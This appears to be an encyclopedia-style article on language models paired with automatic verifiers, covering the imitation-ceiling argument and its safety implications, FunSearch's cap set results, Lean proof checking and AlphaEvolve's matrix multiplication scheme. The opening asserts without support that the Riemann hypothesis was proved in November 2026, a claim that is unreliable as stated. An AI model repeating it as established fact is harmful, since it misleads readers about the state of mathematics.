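# Language models with automatic verifiers and results beyond human knowledge

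## What a verifier adds to a language model, and why human text was thought to set a limit

A large language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Since 2023, several research groups have paired such models with a second program, a verifier, which runs or checks what the model writes and returns a score or verdict without human judgement. These pairs have found mathematical objects, algorithms and proofs that no person had found. In an early case, Google DeepMind's FunSearch broke records on the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics, in December 2023. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, followed in November 2026. These results bear on the common claim that a model trained on human writing cannot know or do more than the people who wrote it. Some people have found that claim reassuring when they think about the dangers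 of AI.

### Learning to predict what people wrote

Developers start with a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate these probabilities, to make the token the writer used more probable. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. To write something, the trained model picks the next token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

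The penalty for each prediction is −log P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the token that came next. Averaged over all the text, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each possible next token. If 30% of the people who write "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", the best possible predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of 30%. The capital is Canberra, but moving that 30% to "Canberra" would make the model a worse predictor.

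### The imitation ceiling

From this description of training there is a short route to a limit:

1. Training makes a model better at one task, predicting what people write.
2. A model that did this perfectly would write as people write, with their knowledge, their skill and their mistakes.
3. Facts and methods that nobody has found are not in what people have written, so predicting the text never calls for them.
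4. Larger models and more text can therefore bring a model up to the level of the people who wrote the text, but not past it.

People disagree about how high this limit, the imitation ceiling, is. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities* describes a party guest who briefly thought that human intelligence and knowledge must bound these models, because they learn from what humans put on the internet. An analysis in the *Journal of Creative Behavior*, described in Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, sets the limit much lower and finds the creative capacity of AI "capped at the level of an average human". Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that existing human data cannot contain new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside what humans currently understand. They suggest that a system trained on the thoughts and expert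 answers of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on those of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics.

The claim that human text limits a model could mean that the model cannot surpass the average writer, the best expert or the whole human record (everything people had found and written down). These are three separate claims. A model could surpass the average writer in every subject using only knowledge already in print. Some early work, including *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), rejected the idea that human text sets a limit.

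The supposed limit mattered for safety because humans can hope to supervise a system of roughly human ability. Overseers could follow its reasoning and recognise a bad plan, and progress would slow as models approached the level of the people they imitate, leaving time to react. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, an essay from the early days of GPT-4, makes this case carefully. It compares language models with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. A program that learns chess or Go by predicting human moves ends up weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by playing to win and for which the human level had no significance. The essay accepts that language models might eventually surpass people. It claims only that imitation pushes them less strongly in that direction, and that "all of their capabilities will still be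 anchored in human capabilities". It also calls the remaining dangers significant and advises developers against training models on tasks that reward long-term consequences.

Silver and Sutton start from nearly the same premise, that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman ability across many important subjects. They conclude that developers should add a source of information other than human text, and a verifier is one such source.

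### The loop of proposer and verifier

In these systems, the language model proposes candidate answers. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lists the other usual parts: a search algorithm, an evaluator (the verifier) and an archive of past candidates. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) describes how a run works. A person first writes the problem as code, with a procedure that scores any candidate program and a simple program to start from. The search algorithm picks some programs from the archive and puts them in the model's prompt. The model writes a new program that builds on them, which is the mutation step of an evolutionary search. The verifier runs and scores the new program, and the best programs go into the archive, where the search algorithm can pick them in later rounds.

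*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The problem is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible by lines, without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. Mathematicians call a figure of points and lines a graph. The 50 points form 1,225 pairs, and each pair is either joined or not, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible graphs, a number with 369 digits. No computer can go through them all, but a computer can check one graph in a moment, because it needs to look at only 19,600 sets of three points and 230,300 sets of four.

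The traditional approach, hill-climbing, starts with a random graph and repeatedly adds or removes a line, keeping the change if the score goes up. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve instead change programs that draw graphs. Calling a language model takes far more computation than moving one line, so the loop can test far fewer candidates. But Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the search tends towards simple and structured objects, because many of the best graphs have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre ones may not. AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that themselves search. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds, so one slow call to the model can lead to millions of quick trials.

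All of this depends on answers being easier to check than to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* uses the example of sudoku, where a puzzle takes a long time to solve but a filled grid is quick to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) concludes that an unreliable generator is acceptable where checking is much easier than generating. It repeats George Pólya's half-joke that you solve a differential equation by looking at it until a solution occurs to you. However you found the solution, you can check it by substituting it into the equation.

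### What repeated guessing can achieve

Suppose one sample from the model is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent. The chance that all N samples fail is (1−p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a million and N is a million, the chance that at least one sample is correct is about 63%. Three million samples raise it to 95%. Without a verifier, the million samples are almost useless, because nothing shows which of them, if any, is correct.

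*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Researchers call this measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Across several tasks, pass@k kept rising as the number of samples grew ten-thousandfold.

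The formula applies to one problem at a time. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed per attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, but 44% remained. Even at a 2% chance, 250 attempts succeed more than 99% of the time, so most of the unfixed faults must have had lower odds than that, and some may have had none. Where p is zero, more samples do not help, because a verifier can only pick from the answers the proposer writes. This calculation does not show how much probability a model trained on human text gives to ideas outside that text.

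Scoring partial progress improves the odds far more. Suppose a record-breaking object is ten improvements away from the starting point, and each improvement has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per sample. If the verifier gives a higher score after each improvement, the archive keeps the improved object and the search continues from there. Each improvement then takes 1,000 samples on average, so all ten take about 10,000. If the score rises only when all ten are in place, a single sample must contain them all, which has a probability of (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰. At a billion samples a second, that would take about 30 trillion years on average.

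The 10,000 figure assumes that every step along the path raises the score and none leads to a dead end. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels when it has a smooth score to improve step by step and sometimes struggles otherwise. A yes-or-no verdict on a complete proof gives no partial score to improve, although a person or machine can break a long proof into lemmas and have each one checked separately. The finer details of the search may matter less. *AgentDiscover* cites a comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which none of 30 fixed search strategies, run on equal budgets, was reliably better than a simple baseline.

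### Searching with a fixed model, or training the model

FunSearch used PaLM 2, an already trained Google model, and kept its weights fixed. It stored each run's discoveries in an archive, so the next problem starts with the same model. In a system like this, the language model still imitates human text and code, and anything new comes from drawing many samples and building on the best.

In reinforcement learning from a verifier, the model produces many answers, the verifier accepts some of them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof worked this way. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The first premise of the imitation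 ceiling no longer holds for such a model, because training now favours correct proofs whether or not a person would have written them. Developers can also run a search with a model trained this way.

### What different verifiers can miss

The most dependable verifiers compute the exact property the problem is about. For example, a program can count the lines in a graph and look for triangles without any need for judgment. The program can still have a bug, and it checks only the graph it is given. Checking a valid graph with 50 points and 175 lines proves that 175 lines are possible, but not that 176 are impossible.

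Practical problems often have no exact score. A rule for assigning jobs to computers has to work on jobs that have not arrived yet, so the verifier tries it in a simulator or on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) notes that the scores used to select programs in systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are empirical and establish no formal properties of the selected code. This hardly matters for a finite object like a graph, which the verifier can measure exactly, but a scheduling rule with a high score may still fail on work unlike the test cases, or may owe its score to a flaw in the simulator. A search for high scores will find such flaws along with real improvements.

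Proof checkers deal with statements that cover infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing can settle. The proof checker used in most of the recent results is Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Mathematicians write both the theorem and its proof in Lean as code. A proof that Lean accepts is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A small program called the kernel does the checking. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the kernel as trusted and the proofs it checks as untrusted. This design suits language models because it makes no difference who or what wrote the proof, or how many failed attempts came before.

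The kernel checks a proof of the formal statement, but somebody has to make sure that this is the statement people care about. In Lean, 2 minus 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel and confirms that it proves that exact statement. Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026, one accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple arithmetic rule, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*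 (2026). De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of them with its own consistency proof, so users can check the same proof several independent ways.

Lean can also miss errors in a written proof when a model translates the proof from ordinary mathematical text into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the model may change the argument so that Lean accepts it. If the Lean statement matches the original theorem, the theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still be wrong.

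A written proof without a formal version needs a grader, either a human reader or another language model. Graders are not verifiers in the sense used here, because they rely on judgement and can overlook mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three included Lean code. Silver and Sutton also object that a system trained on human ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate, so human judgement still limits the system even when it no longer imitates human text.

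### Four questions about novelty

None of these kinds of verifier checks whether a correct answer is new or worth having. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, even though this is uninteresting. Judging what a case shows about the imitation ceiling requires answering four more questions.

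1. Was the answer already in print? Language models have taken in a large part of the published literature, and a kernel accepts a proof from a forgotten paper as readily as a new one. Earlier published work that contains a result, or most of it, is called prior art.
2. Could an older method have found it as easily? Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts with traditional methods could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements. The fair test is to give a search without a language model the same budget, and *Proof-Carrying Evolution* includes random search and genetic algorithms for this reason.
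3. Does it contain an idea that specialists lacked? A record can fall to a list of numbers from which nobody learns anything. It can also fall to a construction that people go on to study, as when one of AlphaEvolve's proposals inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, a co-author of the work with Georgiev.
4. Who supplied the problem and the hints? In AlphaEvolve's case a person chose the question, typically wrote the verifier, and could put expert advice into the prompt, and the model's changes to the code drew on that advice.

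## FunSearch and the cap set problem

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in December 2023. The system is named for its search through functions, meaning short pieces of code. Its main test was the cap set problem. Jordan Ellenberg, a University of Wisconsin mathematician and cap set expert, worked on it with DeepMind's researchers.

### Nine points and no three in a line

In this problem, a point in n dimensions is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points are in a line if, in every position, their numbers are all the same or all different. Equivalently, the numbers in every position add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, and the problem is to find how large a cap set can be.

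In dimension 2, the nine points form a three-by-three grid. They lie on twelve lines: three rows, three columns and six diagonals. Four of the diagonals, such as (0,1), (1,2), (2,0), wrap around from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge.

The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. None of them contains a 2, so no three of them can have three different numbers in any position, and different points cannot agree in every position. Five points cannot form a cap set. Each row could hold at most two of them, so they would have to split into two, two and one. Take the point that is alone in its row. Three other lines pass through it besides the row, and they divide the six points in the other rows into pairs. The remaining four members of the set are among those six points, so two of them must be a pair, which lies in a line with the lone point.

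The largest cap sets grow quickly with dimension. The sizes up to dimension 6 are exact maximums, and those for dimensions 7 and 8 are the largest found before FunSearch.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 | 6,561 |
| Largest cap set | 2 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |

Mathematicians care more about how the maximum size grows in high dimensions. If the largest cap set in dimension n has cₙ points, then cₙ^(1/n) approaches a fixed number, called the growth constant, as n increases. The points without any 2s form a cap set of size 2ⁿ, so the growth constant is at least 2, and it cannot exceed 3. Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that it is below 2.756.

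Lower bounds come from combining small cap sets into large ones. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) explains that joining every point of one cap set to every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension. Repeating this with the 112 points in dimension 6 shows that the constant is at least 112^(1/6), or about 2.195. A cleverer method uses an admissible set, which is a list of recipes. Each recipe assigns one of a few small cap sets to each block of coordinates, and rules on the recipes keep lines out of the result. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), Yves Edel reached a bound of 2.2173 this way in 2004, and Fred Tyrrell raised the bound to 2.2180 using a general-purpose solver for logical constraints. In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), Tyrrell did not expect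 a significant increase from finding more admissible sets by computer.

### One function for the model to write

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) wrote most of the program themselves. Their part, the skeleton, is a greedy procedure that goes through the points from highest to lowest priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model writes only the priority function, which takes a point and returns a number. The verifier counts the points that were added.

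This division of labour means that the output is always a cap set, though a bad priority function produces a small one. The first priority function returns 0 for every point, so the skeleton takes the points in numerical order and ends up with the 2ⁿ points with no coordinate equal to 2. This is the largest possible cap set in dimension 2, but in dimension 8 it has only 256 points.

FunSearch keeps the programs in ten separate populations, or islands. In each round it picks an island at random and chooses two programs from it, favouring high scores and, among programs with the same scores, short code. It pastes both into the prompt as versions 0 and 1 of the function, with the weaker one first, then adds the heading of version 2 and leaves the rest blank. Codey, a version of PaLM 2 for writing code, writes four continuations. An evaluator runs each one in isolation for up to 30 seconds, discards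 any that crash or simply call an earlier version, and stores the others with their scores. Every four hours FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island, so an island that has stopped improving doesn't hold up the others for long.

The priority function does not take into account which points are already in the set. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente et al., 2025) compares this to a chess engine that ranks all its moves before the game begins. The DeepMind team tried functions that used the current set but got no better results.

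### How often it worked, and which parts mattered

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding one.

Large admissible sets were easier to find. All 15 reported runs, on three kinds of admissible set, beat Tyrrell's bound. The team used one kind, I(15,10), to test the parts of the system. A complete I(15,10) set has 3,003 recipes. Finding one took about two million programs, and the team put the cost at $800 to $1,400 of rented computing. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, obtained the figures for the best run. The starting function was 1,161 recipes short of a complete set. The gap fell to 468 after 840 calls to the model, 75 after 88,548 calls, and zero after 1,732,100.

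The team then removed or replaced one part at a time and ran each version five times.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt, not two | 1 of 5 |
| One island, not ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the same opening prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton: the model writes code that orders all the vectors | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder in place of Codey | 0 of 5 |
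| Random changes to the code in place of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With only five runs, the difference between two successes and one or none is weak evidence. The average set sizes are better evidence, and they fell especially far when evolution or the skeleton was removed. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, never found the complete set but still found sets large enough to beat Tyrrell's bound, so the advance did not depend on DeepMind's own model. Random changes did better than the team expected, which suggests that the skeleton and evolution contribute substantially to the results. But after more than 50 million programs, no run with random changes had come within 240 of the complete set's size. The researchers also had to keep adding operations to the list of possible changes by hand, while consulting known good programs.

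FunSearch needed both its language model, Codey, and evolutionary selection. Sampling from the opening prompt without selection fell short, as did evolution without a language model. Codey had learned from human code which edits are sensible, and FunSearch used the score to choose which of them to keep.

To check whether an older method might have found the same sets, the team gave five admissible sets of increasing size to a leading constraint solver, running 1,024 copies for at least 50 hours each. The solver completed only the smallest, while FunSearch completed the first four. The solver completed three when given restrictions that Tyrrell had worked out by hand. FunSearch completed all five after the team added a restriction they had found by reading one of the evolved programs.

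### What mathematicians read in the programs

That program produced a complete admissible set in dimension 12. Its code treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and rotating the numbers within a group left the priority unchanged. The researchers found the same symmetry in the set itself. Fewer than 1% of complete sets of this kind have it, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. The team then rewrote the skeleton to search only symmetric sets, a much smaller space. The bound on the growth constant had risen from 2.2180 to 2.2184 before this change, and it reached 2.2202 afterward.

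The 512-point set also has a pattern. The greedy program adds points in order of priority, and the first 128 points contained no 0s. The next 256 had exactly four non-zero numbers, and the last 128 had five. There are 256 points without 0s in dimension 8, so the set contained half of them, and the researchers looked in the code to find out which half. The priority depended heavily on whether three pairs of positions held equal numbers, and the chosen half were the points where at least two of the three pairs matched. With similar rules for the other points, the researchers could write down the whole set without any search. They noticed that it closely resembled the Hill cap, the 112-point set in dimension 6 that Raymond Hill described in 1973. Ellenberg, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), called FunSearch's solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers".

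The team also tried FunSearch on online bin packing, a practical problem. Objects arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule called best fit puts each object in the fullest bin that has room. On lists of 1,000 objects from a well-known benchmark, best fit used 4.94% more bins than the optimum, and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more. On 100,000 objects with sizes drawn from a bell-like distribution, best fit used 3.79% more and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more.

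FunSearch's rule puts an object in the fullest bin that can hold it only when the fit is very tight. Otherwise, it chooses a bin that will have more space left. No object in the benchmark is smaller than 20, so the gaps of 18 or 19 that best fit often leaves are wasted. The rule's advantage depends on the sizes of the objects, so it may do worse on lists with different sizes.

### Davis's criticism

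Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind told *Technology Review* that FunSearch's solution was "not in the training data" and "wasn't even known". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work in January 2024 and thought the excitement was unwarranted. He did not dispute the results, but argued that the method suits a narrow class of problems, that its mathematical contribution was not unusually great, and that it provides no evidence about the model's knowledge of mathematics. He wrote that, among the ways of applying AI to mathematics, FunSearch "seems like one of the most niche and least promising".

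Davis's most interesting argument is about the model's task. The model receives two functions and writes a third like them, millions of times, without being told the problem or shown the rest of the program. If Codey were replaced with a superhuman mathematician who could state the growth constant and prove it, the mathematician would never get the chance, because nobody would ask. Davis slightly overstates this, since the starting function in the team's code has a one-line description that mentions adding a point "to the cap set", and those words may well have reached the model. But he is right that FunSearch makes little use of anything the model knows about the subject. The result is therefore limited evidence about the model, since a system can pass the human record while the model inside it understands very little of the problem.

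Davis thought the exchange with Ellenberg over the symmetry was the best part of the project, and gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it. That seems too much, because although people recognised the symmetry and saw how to use it, they found it in a program that nobody on the team had written.

He is mostly right about the size of the mathematical contribution. FunSearch raised the lower bound by 0.0022, about three times Tyrrell's gain over Edel. This closed roughly 0.4% of the gap between the lower and upper bounds, which was about 0.54.

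Davis also asked how many other problems the team had tried without success. Ellenberg and colleagues later provided some evidence of how the method does on other problems. They built a version that working mathematicians could run cheaply, and tested seven language models with eight runs each on three problems. The first was the cap set problem in dimension 8. The second, which is connected with gaps between prime numbers, asks for as many whole numbers as possible between 0 and 5,000 that together miss at least one remainder when divided by each prime. The third asks for as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle.

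| Problem | Best known | Best of 56 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set, dimension 8 | 512 | 448 |
| Whole numbers up to 5,000 | 672 | 582 |
| No isosceles triangles | 110 | 96 |

None of these small runs, which cost between 50 cents and $20 each, matched a record. More expensive models did not reliably do better. The two models that reached 448 cost less than a dollar a run, while GPT-4o, at $20, reached only 397. Longer runs did not help much either. One cap set run with 50 times the usual budget reached 370, while the best of eight short runs with the same model reached 379. Ellenberg and colleagues suspect that the model sticks too closely to its own earlier choices, which are always in the prompt, and recommend many short runs.

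These models might also have had an unfair advantage, because FunSearch's winning program was already public when developers trained some of them. Their scores showed no sign that any of them had memorised it.

The tests support Davis in another way, because the results depended heavily on how people set up the problem. When the skeleton removed points from a full grid instead of adding them to an empty one, the evolved functions did worse on average than removing points at random. But the method did find something general, since functions evolved on a small grid also beat random priorities on much larger grids, largely by favouring points near the edge. The researchers admit that favouring these points is obvious in hindsight but had not occurred to them.

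Davis was right that the method needs a quick verifier, a graded score and a problem that a program of the chosen form can solve, but his forecast was less accurate. Far more problems meet those conditions than "niche" suggests. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, does not have the restriction that Davis found strange, because its prompts can include expert advice. Omar Fawzi, a member of the FunSearch team, reported in 2026 that AlphaEvolve had helped advance hundreds of mathematical problems.

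In an example from outside DeepMind, Hametner and Solymosi (2026), in *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations*, looked for large sets of whole numbers up to N with no non-trivial solutions to 3x + y = 2z + 2w. Imre Ruzsa asked in 1993 whether such sets could grow substantially faster than the square root of N, and the question is number 16 on Ben Green's list of open problems. AlphaEvolve found a suitable set of 15 points in a small finite space. Hametner and Solymosi proved a theorem that turns such a set into arbitrarily large ones, which raised the exponent of N from 0.5 to about 0.56.

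### What has happened to the records

Other researchers have since beaten FunSearch's bound on the growth constant several times. In *X-evolve*, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve families of solutions and reached a bound of 2.2203 with an admissible set of 1,270,863 recipes. In June 2026 Hametner and Tyrrell proved that no single cap set gives the best possible bound through products alone. Their method always yields an improvement, though it would have changed the record at that time only in the 452nd decimal place.

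*A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) reports that Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175. Lu, an independent researcher, then proved in November that the constant is above 2.2292. This improves on *X-evolve*'s bound by 0.0089, about four times FunSearch's gain. Lu did this by changing the construction. Earlier methods required the small building blocks to be free of lines, whereas Lu allows lines inside the blocks and combines them so that the final set has none. FunSearch could not have made this change, because people had fixed the construction in the skeleton before the search began.

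The 512-point set is still the largest known in dimension 8, and mathematicians now understand it much better. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) shows how to build it from the Hill cap, which has 112 points in six dimensions. The construction replaces two of the six coordinates with four new ones. The 16 points that have 0 in both of the replaced coordinates become eight points each, and the other 96 become four each, for a total of 16 × 8 + 96 × 4 = 512.

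Holden's derivation partly supports the view that FunSearch recombined known ideas, since the main ingredient had been in print for 50 years. Still, the record was 496 before FunSearch, and Holden worked out the derivation after FunSearch's answer was published. The same step, applied to the 236-point set in dimension 7, gives 1,104 points in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082. The new set has three layers, and both outer layers are copies of FunSearch's 512 points. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, helped Holden with the computational exploration, the code and the manuscript.

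## AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices whenever they draw a three-dimensional scene or run a neural network, so computer scientists have long looked for ways to do it in fewer steps. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. The saving grows when the same method is applied to larger matrices.

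### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Take two 2×2 matrices with entries a, b, c, d and e, f, g, h, reading along the rows. Their product has four entries: ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh. Computing these as written takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that seven are enough:

- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
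- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries:

- ae + bg = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- af + bh = m₃ + m₅
- ce + dg = m₂ + m₄
- cf + dh = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

For single numbers this is not worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but requires 14 more additions and subtractions. It helps when the letters stand for blocks of a larger matrix. Adding two n×n blocks takes n² additions, while multiplying them the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, so for large blocks the extra additions take little time compared with the multiplication saved. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that a fast algorithm for small matrices can be used to build one for larger matrices, although even the 3×3 case is not fully solved.

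A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks. Strassen's scheme multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, and each block product takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of 64. Every further doubling of the size multiplies the count by seven, so an n×n product takes about n^2.807 multiplications, where 2.807 is log 7 / log 2. A scheme that multiplies m×m matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r / log m. For 4×4 matrices, 64 multiplications give an exponent of 3, 49 give 2.807 and 48 give 2.792.

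Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices with a 4×4 scheme takes five levels of recursion. The ordinary method uses about 1.07 billion multiplications, the 49-multiplication scheme 282 million and the 48-multiplication scheme 255 million. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level therefore reduces the total by about 10%.

A scheme works on blocks like this only if it never relies on swapping the order of a multiplication, because xy and yx are equal for numbers but usually differ for matrices. Strassen's scheme meets this condition because every multiplication has entries of the first matrix on the left and entries of the second on the right.

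### From one function to whole programs

FunSearch's language model wrote one short function, and people set the rest of the program in advance. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user marks the parts of a program that may change, and these can run to hundreds of lines. The prompt contains the current program and several earlier ones with their scores, and the user can add background such as equations or a research paper.

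Two models propose changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies most of the candidates, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones. Each answer is a list of edits that specify which lines to find and what to replace them with.

The verifier may return several scores instead of one. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one of them, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the models more varied examples to build on. Tests can also run in stages, with quick ones first to filter out bad programs. AlphaEvolve can therefore use around 100 hours of computing to test one promising candidate, while FunSearch needed each test to finish within 20 minutes.

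AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, called this "a remarkable and unexpected improvement", although he was sceptical about much else. Better models seem to be part of the reason. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when the team restricted it to a single small model.

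Performance also fell when the team removed the background information from the prompt, allowed changes to only one part of the program, or always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. Each of these results is an average over three runs. Davis's objection that FunSearch made little use of what its model knew is weaker for AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve's results depended on both the model's ability and the information it received.

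### How AlphaEvolve reached 48

The Gemini models rewrote a numerical optimiser, a program that adjusts numbers to reduce an error, and the optimiser found the 48 multiplications.

In any such scheme, each multiplication is a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries times a weighted sum of the second's 16 entries. Another 16 weights determine how much of the product goes into each entry of the answer. That makes 48 weights per multiplication, so a scheme with 48 multiplications consists of 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights.

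The weights must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for every combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer. Each equation contains a sum of 48 terms, one for each multiplication, and each term is the product of the three weights that multiplication gives to those entries. The sum must be 1 for the 64 combinations in which the product of the two matrix entries belongs in that entry of the answer, and 0 for the rest. Mathematicians call a solution a decomposition of the matrix multiplication tensor, and they call the smallest possible number of multiplications the tensor's rank.

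A standard way to search for a solution is to start with random weights, measure how far the equations are from holding, and repeatedly adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a simple program that did this. The verifier ran each edited version from many random starting points on a chosen set of matrix sizes. For each size, it recorded the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often the program reached that number.

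The team's published example shows the optimiser after 15 rounds of edits. The edited version adds random noise to the weights and to the nudges, and occasionally replaces some weights with random values, which helps the search escape dead ends. It also penalises very large weights. Another penalty, which grows during the run, pulls the weights towards whole numbers and halves. The team had asked for such values in the prompt because it rounded the weights at the end to get an exact scheme.

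Machine-learning engineers would recognise most of these tricks, but the scheme they led to was not in the human record.

Anyone can check the scheme by substituting its 2,304 weights into the 4,096 equations and doing the arithmetic exactly. The check does not rule out a scheme with 47 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known count for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes the team tried. Some of the results were:

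| Matrices multiplied | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

At least one of the 14 results follows from another. A 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 matrices side by side, so using the new 4×4 scheme twice gives the 96-multiplication result. The 4×4 result came from a simple starting program, but for some other sizes the team got further by first adding its own ideas to the program.

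### Was it the first advance in 56 years?

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48-multiplication scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting after 56 years. Several older schemes use 48 multiplications or fewer, but in other settings.

In 1968, a year before Strassen's discovery, Shmuel Winograd published a method based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

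The left side has two multiplications and the right side has three, but two of the three can be reused because x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of the answer needs two new multiplications, which makes 32. The four rows need eight more and the four columns another eight, for a total of 48.

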